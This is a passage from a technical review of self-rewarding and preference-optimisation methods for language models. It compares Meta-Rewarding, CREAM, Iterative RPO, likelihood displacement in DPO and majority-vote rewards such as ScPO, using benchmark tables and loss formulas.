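| Round 2 | 32.66% | 30.38% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Round 3 | 35.45% | 34.87% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Round 4 | 39.44% | 35.49% | 29.1% | 27.3% |

A rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for a model of this size, and length can't explain much of it. But about three quarters of the rise also occurred in the run without the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard the two runs finish 1.8 points apart, less than the margin of error of about two points on each score.

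The timing is also odd, because the run with the meta-judge was only 0.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 after round three. Nearly all of its final four-point lead came in round four, when neither run was training its judge. The Meta-Rewarding run also used stronger length control from round two onwards, so the meta-judge wasn't the only difference between the two.

The meta-judge is meant to make the model a better judge. On human-ranked answers from Open Assistant, the model's agreement with people rose from 62.8% to 66.6% after two rounds but fell back to 63.0% after four. On 170 pairs of the starting model's own answers, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, against 53.0% in the run without the meta-judge. The difference is about eight pairs, and chance agreement is 50%. In another test, each final model picked its best and worst out of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared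 the two. GPT-4 agreed with the models' choices about equally often in both runs (64.5% and 64.4%). It is therefore doubtful that better judging produced the extra four points.

Wu and colleagues also divided the AlpacaEval questions into 18 categories. The model improved in 17 of them, clearly in science, gaming and literature but only slightly in mathematics and travel. Travel questions rarely require a chain of reasoning, so weak reasoning can't fully explain the small gains. The training prompts came from the original experiment and had the same shortage of mathematics. The researchers didn't run GSM8K or any other reasoning test with an answer key, so the evidence on mathematics is GPT-4's judgments of a small group of answers.

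### How the judge drifted towards full marks

Training the meta-judge on its own comparisons made it more biased. When two judgements gave the same answer different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time in round one and 98% of the time in round two, by which point it was hardly comparing the reasoning in the judgements. When the two scores were equal, it picked the judgement shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%.

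This bias reinforces itself, because DPO trains the judge to be generous if the generous judgement nearly always wins. In two rounds, the average score for a fixed set of answers from the starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. That left little room to score a better answer above a good one. The judge partly made up for this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues list the early saturation of scores as a limitation, and say that the meta-judge's preference for one position hindered further progress in round three.

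Adding a meta-judge doesn't add information, because it is the same model with the same rubric. If the model misses an arithmetic mistake when it grades an answer, it will probably miss it again when it compares two gradings. Later researchers looked for other signs that a label might be wrong.

### CREAM: agreement between successive models

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argued that the loop does harm by forcing the model to choose between answers of similar quality. When two answers are about equally good, the label is close to random, but DPO treats it as certain, and the next model learns the error. Their method compares how the current model and the previous round's model rank the same answers. If the two models often disagree, the method gives the labels less weight.

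CREAM doesn't ask the model for a written grade, because the researchers found that models of around 7 billion parameters are too weak for that. It uses the log-ratio from the DPO loss, with the initial model as the reference. The current model writes five answers to each prompt. The current and the previous model each rank the five by this measure, which gives ten pairs of answers to compare. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss for each pair is then

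$$\mathcal{L} = -\,C\log\sigma(m) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the margin from the DPO loss. The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second is DPO with the labels swapped. Ordinary DPO always rewards a larger margin, but this loss is lowest where $\sigma(m)=C$. With $C$ at 0.9, the margin settles at about 2.2. With $C$ at 0.5, it settles at zero, and the model learns no preference at all. Since $C$ is a single number for the whole round, the method can't pick out individual bad labels. It makes the model more cautious about all of them.

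Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about this size on 21,000 prompts, which included the training questions of GSM8K and ARC without their answers. Yuan and colleagues had attributed their weak results in mathematics to a shortage of such prompts. Even with plenty of them, ordinary self-rewarding with the log-ratio lowered Llama 3's GSM8K score from 78.4% to 77.5% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 81.7%. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 rose from 80.1% to 83.4% with CREAM and to 81.2% with ordinary self-rewarding. Llama 2, a much weaker model, gained two points on GSM8K with CREAM and almost nothing on ARC-Challenge, where ordinary self-rewarding lowered its score from 48.5% to 34.5%.

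The difference grew over three more rounds with Llama 3. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 59.3% on GSM8K and CREAM at 82.5%. CREAM's clearest effect is thus to stop the loop from damaging the model, though it also improves the model modestly.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. A version with a fixed, hand-picked $C$ reached only 79.2% after two rounds, so either the exact value matters a lot or scores vary by a couple of points from run to run. The paper also gives two values of $C$, 0.73 and 0.39, apparently for the same first round. If the lower one is right, the swapped labels had more weight than the original ones, and the model was learning to prefer the answers it had ranked last. Even at the end, at most 70% of the model's rankings were right.

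### Agreement between two rewards in the same model

CREAM compares two models, but a single model's preferences can also be inconsistent. Its written grades and its log-ratios each give a preference between two responses. In a study published in February 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran the original loop on Mistral 7B and found that the two measures disagreed on 50% to 52% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

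Their remedy, self-consistent internal rewards, adds a loss that pulls the two preferences towards each other whenever either gives one answer a probability above 0.7. DPO then trains only on pairs where both preferences favour the same answer. The labels come from the current model at each training step, so they change during the round. For the judge's preference, the researchers average over two wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers, and in later rounds they subtract a small penalty for length.

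They checked the labels on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. In ordinary self-rewarding, the judge was right about half the time with Mistral 7B and about 60% of the time with the version tuned for conversation. Labels on which the two readings agreed were more accurate than those from either reading alone. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a label is right, although both readings come from one network and can make the same mistake.

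In chat, the method raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 24.9% over three rounds, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. Win rates that aren't corrected for length can be very misleading. For the conversational version, ordinary self-rewarding raised the uncorrected rate from 16.1% to 28.4% as the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

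GSM8K scores barely changed, going from 36.6% to 36.5% for Mistral 7B and from 49.2% to 48.9% for the conversational version. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to training prompts that had little to do with mathematics. The learning rate can't be the main reason, since the same training more than doubled the win rate in chat. The prompts are a better explanation, since they came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

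### Temporal Self-Rewarding: pairs from different generations

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers instead of the labels. As the model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best, and the two become hard to tell apart. In an ordinary self-rewarding run with Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

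DPO's update depends on the difference between two gradients, one for each answer, so it nearly vanishes when the answers are nearly the same. The researchers prove that this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete, so the proof supports the intuition without establishing it for text.

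Their method takes the two answers in a pair from different stages of training. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one, and as training goes on this will more often be an old answer. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
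2. The future model writes seven more answers to the same prompts. If the current model scores one of them above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. DPO then trains the current model on the improved pairs.

Because each round trains two models, the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Their method raised Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate from 8.7% to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Without length control, their method raised the win rate from 6.0% to 29.4%, and answers became about 50% longer. Most of the advantage came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds without the future model still reached 25.7%. The advantage was smaller for the other model sizes, at about three points for Llama-3.1-70B and close to zero for a 3-billion-parameter model.

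The method gives the judge easier comparisons but doesn't improve the judge itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the ordinary loop working at least a little. GPT-4o had also graded the examples the judge learned from. When the researchers used a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead, the Arena-Hard score rose from 14.6% to 22.4%, so the model's own judgement was still limiting its performance.

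On GSM8K, Meta-Rewarding raised the model's score from 53.0% to 56.3%, while ordinary self-rewarding raised it to 55.0%. The researchers call the 1.3-point difference between the methods substantial, but it amounts to fewer than twenty problems. With Meta-Rewarding, the ARC-Challenge score rose from 53.1% to 54.9%. The largest gain outside chat was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the score rose from 22.0% to 26.2%, or about seven more problems solved.

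### Gains in chat and in reasoning

Each result in the table is the change from before preference training to the last round. The Meta-Rewarding row instead starts from the unmodified Llama model. The figures in brackets are the final scores with ordinary self-rewarding.

| Method and model | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% → 39.4% (35.5%) | not tested |
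| CREAM, Llama 3 | not tested | 78.4% → 81.7% (77.5%) |
| Self-consistent internal rewards, Mistral 7B | 10.8% → 24.9% (10.7%) | 36.6% → 36.5% (35.6%) |
| Self-consistent internal rewards, Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.1% → 35.0% (24.0%) | 49.2% → 48.9% (49.8%) |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% → 27.9% (19.9%) | 53.0% → 56.3% (55.0%) |

Neither of the two methods tested on both chat and reasoning helped reasoning as much as chat. Points of win rate and points of accuracy aren't equivalent, but the contrast holds however one is converted to the other. Mistral 7B didn't improve on GSM8K even though it failed almost two thirds of the problems, which left it plenty of room.

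CREAM could be the exception. It is the only one of the four whose training prompts included GSM8K questions, and the only one that turned a loss in mathematics into a gain. This suggests that suitable prompts are necessary but not sufficient, because ordinary self-rewarding used the same prompts and got worse. CREAM's only test of chat was direct comparisons judged by GPT-4o, in which it beat ordinary self-rewarding, so the size of its gain in chat can't be compared with the others.

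All four methods use the model's own preferences to try to make the judge reliable, and none checks whether an answer is correct. If a model consistently prefers well-presented solutions, its successive versions will agree on them, and its grades may agree with its log-ratios, even when the final number is wrong.

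## Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization: the same loop with an answer key

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) appeared in April, three months after the original self-rewarding experiment, and involved several of the same researchers. It applies a similar loop to questions with known answers. Unlike the original, it keeps one fixed set of prompts instead of generating new ones, labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the correct one, and adds a term to the DPO loss. It leaves out the model judge because earlier work had found that language models are poor at checking whether an answer is correct. The results give an idea of how much the loop can improve reasoning when the labels are right, though this is no longer self-rewarding training.

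### Building the pairs

The starting model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which the original experiment had used only to write prompts. The researchers trained it separately on GSM8K, MATH and ARC. For GSM8K, they used only the roughly 7,500 training problems. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, each with a chain of reasoning and a final answer. A program then sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect by final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

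On some problems all 30 solutions may be wrong, which would leave none to mark as chosen. The researchers therefore added GSM8K's human-written solution to the correct ones for each problem, so there was always at least one. They skipped problems with no wrong solutions. For the rest, the program paired correct and wrong solutions by going down the two lists in parallel, restarting a list when it ran out, until it had 10 pairs. If a problem had only three wrong solutions, each would appear in three or four pairs.

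This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round, compared with a few thousand in the original experiment. The researchers expected wrong solutions to become scarce as the model improved, so from the third round on they raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which made the answers more random. They decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 1,000 held-back problems, whereas the original experiment had used Claude 2's preferences.

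The set-up for MATH was similar, with 20 solutions and 15 pairs per problem, while ARC used 30 solutions and 20 pairs. ARC has no human-written reasoning, so questions that the model never got right dropped out. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random would still produce seven or eight "correct" solutions out of 30, so some of the chosen solutions must contain bad reasoning.

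### The NLL term

The loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The first part is the ordinary DPO loss, with the model from the previous round as the reference. The second part is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, including the reasoning, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. The term shrinks as the chosen solution becomes more likely. Supervised training minimises the same quantity, so the combined loss amounts to DPO and supervised training on the chosen solutions at the same time. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

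The NLL term makes little difference early in training but becomes stronger than the DPO term once the model separates the chosen and rejected solutions well. Suppose the chosen solution has 100 tokens. At the start, when the margin is zero, the DPO term pushes the log-probability of the chosen solution up with a strength of βσ(0), or 0.05, and pushes that of the rejected one down equally hard. The NLL term adds an upward push of α/100, or 0.01, on the chosen solution only. Once the margin has grown to 3, the DPO push has shrunk to about 0.005, but the NLL push is still 0.01.

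### Results over four rounds

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 19.9% | 86.2% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 20.8% | 86.7% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |
| Starting model, majority vote of 32 | 70.7% | 18.8% | 82.9% |
| Last round, majority vote of 32 | 88.7% | 29.1% | 87.9% |

A gain of 26 points from a few thousand training problems was far more than any self-rewarding method had achieved in mathematics. The scores themselves are now dated, since Llama 2 is from 2023 and GPT-4 had already scored 92.0% on GSM8K.

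Two thirds of the GSM8K gain came in the first round. The later rounds added 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, a slowdown Pang and colleagues attribute partly to reusing the same problems. On ARC the number of usable pairs also fell, from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave wrong answers to many of the questions. Still, repeating the loop helped more than adding data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave a GSM8K score of 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round with new solutions.

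After training, a single answer from the model was more accurate on GSM8K than a majority vote over 32 answers from the starting model. This gain doesn't show that the model could solve new kinds of problem. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable loop with an answer key on smaller models that could call a Python interpreter. Preference training raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, only for small k. With more than 16 attempts, the share was about the same before and after training. In their experiment, the loop made the models more likely to give correct solutions they could already find by repeated sampling, which is what Yuan and colleagues had hoped self-rewarding would do.

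We can't attribute the whole difference between Pang and colleagues' results and the original self-rewarding results to the answer key, because other things changed too. The prompts were mathematics problems of the same kind as the test, there were about ten times as many pairs, and the loss was different. Suitable prompts probably weren't enough by themselves, since ordinary self-rewarding made the model worse at GSM8K in the CREAM experiment even with such prompts. The effect of the loss is easier to isolate, because Pang and colleagues trained with several losses on the same first-round data.

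### The same solutions with different losses

| Training on first-round solutions | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Supervised, on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, plain DPO gained 6.2 points and DPO with the NLL term gained 17.5. Both runs used the same pairs with the same labels, so correct labels alone were not enough to produce the larger gain. Plain DPO even did worse than supervised training on the chosen solutions, which means the model learned less from correct and wrong solutions together than from the correct ones alone.

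Supervised training alone wasn't enough either. Pang and colleagues found that training only on the chosen solutions raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much. Both kinds of solution come from the same model and answer the same question, so learning to write one mostly teaches the model to write the other. DPO adds the missing contrast by training the model to favor chosen solutions over rejected ones. But the two had to run together. Supervised training followed by DPO reached only 60.3%, while DPO with the NLL term scored 73.1% whether or not it started from the supervised model.

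The pattern was different on the other two tests. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO produced five of the seven points gained and clearly beat supervised training, so the NLL term mattered much less. On MATH, plain DPO produced no gain, while supervised training accounted for most of the improvement.

Pang and colleagues point to the probability of the chosen solutions to explain the results. On GSM8K, this probability fell during plain DPO training, especially when they started from the supervised model, and rose when they added the NLL term. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in every case.

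### How a correct solution loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, and it falls as the gap widens. With β at 0.1 again, suppose training has left the chosen solution with a log-ratio of −5 and the rejected one with −20. The model is now about 150 times less likely to write the correct solution than before training, and nearly 500 million times less likely to write the wrong one. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 − (−20)) = 1.5, and the loss is −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20. This is lower than the loss of 0.47 in the earlier example, where the chosen answer had become more likely, so DPO favors the case where the correct solution loses most of its probability.

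In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the lost probability moved to answers outside the training pairs. *MaPPO* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" from earlier work, in which most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely under the model.

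In mathematics this can be harmless, because there are many ways to write the same correct argument. If one wording becomes 150 times less likely, accuracy doesn't fall when the lost probability goes to other correct wordings, but it does when the probability goes to wrong solutions or garbled text.

Pairs of mathematical solutions seem especially prone to displacement because they often share most of their text. For example, both solutions to the pens problem might begin "Twelve pens make four lots of three, so they cost 4 ×", with the chosen one continuing "2 = £8" and the rejected one "3 = £12". The shared opening contributes the same amount to both log-ratios, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one from the other. The loss therefore doesn't depend on whether the opening becomes more or less likely, even though the correct solution needs it.

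After the first difference, the two solutions' contributions to the update no longer cancel exactly, but the model is in a similar internal state in both and often has to produce the same kind of token next. An update that makes these tokens less likely in the wrong solution can easily make them less likely in the correct one too. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives conditions under which this happens. The token that distinguishes the two answers becomes more likely in the chosen answer and less likely in the rejected one, as intended, but the tokens after it become less likely in both. One sufficient condition is that the model already assigns these later tokens at least as much probability in the chosen answer as in the rejected one.

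Pal and colleagues had made a similar argument early in 2024, when they proposed DPO-Positive, a DPO variant designed to keep the chosen answer from losing probability. According to *MaPPO*, they showed mathematically and experimentally that the average DPO update often makes the chosen answer less likely. They suggested that the risk is greatest for pairs with a small edit distance, where a few insertions, deletions or replacements turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues group DPO-Positive with the losses that, like the one Pang and colleagues used, add a supervised term for the chosen answer.

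Shared text can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement with answers only one token long. When they trained Llama-3-8B to answer "Sure" rather than "Yes" to a single prompt, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to as low as 0.39 on average, and "No", "Never" and "Maybe" were among the words that became more likely. "Sure" and "Yes" have no text in common, but they mean nearly the same thing, and the model represents them similarly.

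From a simplified model of training, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

At each position in an answer, the language model computes a vector and uses it to calculate the probabilities of the next token. $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the sum over the rejected one. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions, and $\lVert H_w\rVert^2$ is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly, and it tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer.

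The researchers ranked the pairs in two chat data sets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained a model on each group separately. The chosen answers gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more of it as the scores rose. Ranking the pairs by edit distance instead barely predicted these changes.

This is good evidence against edit distance as a general measure of risk, but weaker evidence against it in mathematics, where the two solutions in a pair are often closer in wording than two chat answers. If the solutions share most of their tokens, the model will probably also represent them similarly, so such pairs should cause trouble under both explanations. Pang and colleagues paired solutions in list order, regardless of how similar they were.

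An answer key may add to the problem. The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO assumes that a judge sometimes prefers the worse answer, which keeps the ideal margin finite. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that with an answer key, the correct solution is always preferred. This makes the ideal margin infinite, and the ideal model gives the wrong solution a probability of zero whatever β is. In practice, training stops long before that, but the β penalty no longer determines when it should stop. If the wrong solution shares many tokens with the correct one, lowering its probability indefinitely can damage the model as a whole.

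Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, see the main weakness as treating each solution as a single unit, since rejecting a whole solution also penalises its correct steps. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) goes further and calls relative ranking unsuitable for reasoning, where an answer must be right, not just better than another. Late in its own DPO runs, the probability of the chosen solutions stopped rising while that of the rejected ones fell rapidly.

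In Pang and colleagues' experiments, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions on GSM8K but barely raised it on MATH and ARC. Accuracy improved by five points on ARC and not at all on MATH, so we can't predict from the change in the chosen solutions' probability whether accuracy will improve.

### Later tests of the NLL term

Xiong and colleagues tested the NLL term on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. As in Pang and colleagues' experiment, an answer key supplied the labels and the model wrote 30 solutions per problem. The main difference was that Xiong and colleagues first gave the model three passes of supervised training on 510,000 worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. For comparison, they also started from a version that had only 100 steps of this training, just enough to learn to use the Python interpreter.

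| Preparation and test | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full preparation, GSM8K | 77.5% | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| Full preparation, MATH | 46.1% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| 100 steps, GSM8K | 50.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
| 100 steps, MATH | 23.7% | 27.9% | 30.1% |

The figures for full preparation cover up to three rounds, while the figures for 100 steps cover only one. The NLL term helped the poorly prepared model and slightly hurt the well-prepared one. The drops of about two points come from single runs and could partly be chance. Still, the well-prepared model didn't need the term, since it improved by more than five points on both tests without it.

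In the third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of about −166 without the NLL term and −126 with it. The run without the term was more accurate even though its chosen solutions were far less likely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low probability for the chosen solutions itself harms reasoning. Xiong and colleagues think the NLL term narrows the range of solutions the model writes and so gives it less varied training data in later rounds.

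They attribute the disagreement with Pang and colleagues to the starting model. Llama-2-70B-Chat was a general conversational model with no special training in mathematics, so it resembled their own poorly prepared version. One of Pang and colleagues' comparisons seems to count against this explanation, because plain DPO did no better after supervised training. But that training used solutions from the first round and brought the model only to 65.2%, so the model may still have been underprepared.

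The learning rate is another possible reason. Xiong and colleagues saw their model's reasoning collapse after a few steps of DPO at a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. DPO improved the model when they used 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 4 × 10⁻⁷ and sampled solutions from recent versions of the model. Pang and colleagues tried several values of α and β but report only one learning rate, 7 × 10⁻⁷, so plain DPO might have reached more than 61.8% with a lower one. However, the two models differ tenfold in size, and a rate that is too high for one may not be too high for the other.

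Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also found no benefit from the NLL term when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an answer key. They sampled new solutions during training instead of once per round, and they attribute the result to the chosen solutions losing hardly any probability. They didn't test the term with solutions fixed in advance, which is the condition closest to each of Pang and colleagues' rounds, so their result narrows the scope of the earlier finding but doesn't contradict it.

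They also noticed that dividing the term by the length of the solution can make training favour short solutions. With α at 1, a 50-token solution gets an upward push of 0.02, while a 200-token solution gets only 0.005. This could be a drawback on hard problems that need many steps.

Choosing different pairs may work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs in which both answers were usually refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the fall, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate by more than the supervised term did. Researchers could filter pairs of mathematical solutions the same way, though Razin and colleagues didn't test this.

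The NLL term therefore seems to fix a particular weakness of DPO, and may not be needed for learning to reason in general. It helped most when the starting model had little preparation in mathematics and trained for a long time on solutions sampled in advance. Plain DPO with an answer key also improved mathematical reasoning when the model was better prepared, took smaller steps or trained on fresher solutions.

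## Majority votes as the reward

Training with an answer key works only on problems that someone has already solved. A majority vote over the model's own solutions removes this requirement. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used such votes to build preference pairs in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO), first released in November 2024. Like Pang and colleagues, they left out the model judge because of its poor record in checking solutions. Several members of the ScPO team had also worked on the original self-rewarding experiment and on its answer-key version.

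### How ScPO turns votes into preference pairs

A round of ScPO on mathematics problems has five steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes new problems modelled on four examples from the training set. Nobody supplies the answers.
2. The model in training writes eight solutions to each problem.
3. A program counts how many of the eight reach each final answer.
4. If the most common answer has fewer than half of the votes, the program drops the problem. Otherwise it picks one solution with the most common answer as the chosen one and one with the rarest answer as the rejected one.
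5. The model trains on the pairs with a weighted loss.

The threshold in step 4 also filters out badly written problems. If a generated problem lacks necessary information, the model has to guess it, and its solutions will rarely agree. But as the model improves, all eight solutions may agree, leaving none to reject. The researchers therefore drew eight more at a higher temperature to find rejected solutions.

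The loss is the one Pang and colleagues used, DPO plus an NLL term, multiplied by a weight $c$ for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = c\left[-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right],\qquad c=\frac{V_w-V_l}{k}$$

$V_w$ and $V_l$ are the numbers of votes for the chosen and rejected solutions' answers, and $k$ is the number of solutions sampled. Suppose six of the eight solutions to the pens problem end in £8, one in £24 and one in £6. The weight is (6 − 1)/8, or about 0.63. If only four had ended in £8 and the other four had all given different answers, the weight would be 0.38, and the pair would change the model less. After one round of training, the model scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 17.4% on MATH with these weights, compared with 58.5% and 15.9% when every weight was set to 1.

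Prasad and colleagues also tested the vote threshold on MATH. They used the true answers to measure how much more often the chosen solution was correct than the rejected one.

| Votes required | Chosen minus rejected accuracy | Pairs | MATH score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

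A stricter threshold gives more accurate labels but fewer of them. A 70% threshold produced the most accurate pairs in the test, but the model barely improved on its starting score of 14.5%.

### Votes compared with other labels

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B without conversational tuning, because Meta might have trained the tuned version on the answers to these problems. Every trained model in the table went through two rounds of training.

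| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Outside reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Majority vote, supervised training on the winners only | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Majority vote, ScPO | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer key, plus votes on generated problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B did about as well when trained with ScPO as with true answers, scoring 64.2% against 65.5% on GSM8K and 23.2% against 22.9% on MATH. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because ScPO also trained on generated problems, while the run with true answers used only the original ones. ScPO needed the extra problems on MATH because only about 600 of the original problems passed the vote threshold in the first round, while the true answers yielded pairs for 2,700.

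Prasad and colleagues did not run the loop with the model as its own judge. Their closest comparison is with ArmoRM, a separate reward model that should have done well on GSM8K and MATH because it had been trained on their training sets. ArmoRM ranked a wrong solution above a correct one more often than the vote did. The vote produced more ties, but these do no harm because they have zero weight.

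Rejected solutions again contributed a lot: the supervised run, which used the same voting without them, finished seven points behind ScPO on GSM8K.

The starting model's low score probably makes all of these methods look more effective than they are. A model that has never learned to answer questions may fail because it doesn't finish with a clear answer, and almost any training on well-formed solutions would correct that. The researchers also used about 800 held-back problems with known answers to set the vote threshold and decide which copy of the model to keep, so the experiment didn't rely only on the model's own votes.

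Most of the improvement on GSM8K came in the first round. In the second, single-answer accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.9%, while the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers stayed at about 71%. The second round thus mainly brought single answers closer to the majority vote. A third round added 0.3 points.

### Logic puzzles

ScPO also improved a model on logic, where the original self-rewarding loop had achieved little. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 puzzles about people living in a row of houses. The solver uses clues such as "Peter is in the second house" to work out, for example, who drinks tea and who drinks milk. The answer is a complete table, which counts as correct only if every cell is correct.

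Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 11.6% of the ZebraLogic puzzles before training and 18.1% after two rounds, slightly more than the 17.2% solved by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. One round of training with the outside reward model lowered the score to 11.3%. The researchers had no comparison run that used the correct answers, because ZebraLogic's developers publish the puzzles without solutions. For the same reason, the model trained on the test puzzles and reworded copies of them, but never on the solutions.

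Votes predicted correctness better on ZebraLogic than in mathematics. Prasad and colleagues measured the association with Somers' D, which is 1 if the solution with more votes is always at least as accurate and 0 if votes are unrelated to accuracy. It was 0.92 on ZebraLogic, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. This is probably because a whole table can be wrong in far more ways than a single number, so two wrong solutions seldom match. The researchers could therefore accept a table in the first round even if only two of sixteen solutions agreed on it.

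Nearly all of the gain was on easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%. If a model almost never produces the right table, the correct answer can't collect votes.

### When the most common answer is wrong

A vote can also reward a wrong answer on problems the model often solves. Suppose that 40% of its solutions to a problem reach the right answer, 45% reach the same wrong answer, and 15% give various other answers. A typical sample of 20 solutions would contain nine with the shared wrong answer and eight with the right one, so the wrong answer would win the vote.

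With a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise, the GRPO formula gives the nine solutions with the shared mistake an advantage of +1.11 each. The eight correct solutions get −0.90, the same as the three scattered ones. With an answer key, the correct solutions would get +1.22 and all the others −0.82. Training on the vote makes the shared mistake more common, so it will win the next vote by a larger margin.

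ScPO's threshold would exclude this problem if the model wrote 20 solutions, since nine votes are fewer than half. With only eight solutions, the result depends more on chance. The mistake would be chosen about 45% of the time and the correct answer about 33%, and otherwise the model would learn nothing from the problem. The threshold would not exclude a problem where 70% of the solutions make the same mistake, and ScPO would give the resulting pair a high weight.

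*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows mathematically that if a model is trained on a single prompt and rewarded for giving the most common answer, the probability of its initially most likely answer approaches 1 in the long run, whether or not that answer is correct. If this happened separately on every problem, the model's single answers would become as accurate as its initial majority vote, but no more accurate. A model can exceed this limit only if what it learns on one problem carries over to others.

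The difficulty of the problems affects how often the shared mistake wins. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, so a majority reward undervalues them. *RESTRAIN* tries to limit the damage by weighting every answer by its frequency instead of using only the most common one. In the example, the correct answer would count for almost as much as the mistake. When agreement is very low, *RESTRAIN* penalises every solution to the problem, on the grounds that none of them is reliable.

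### The vote as a reward in reinforcement learning

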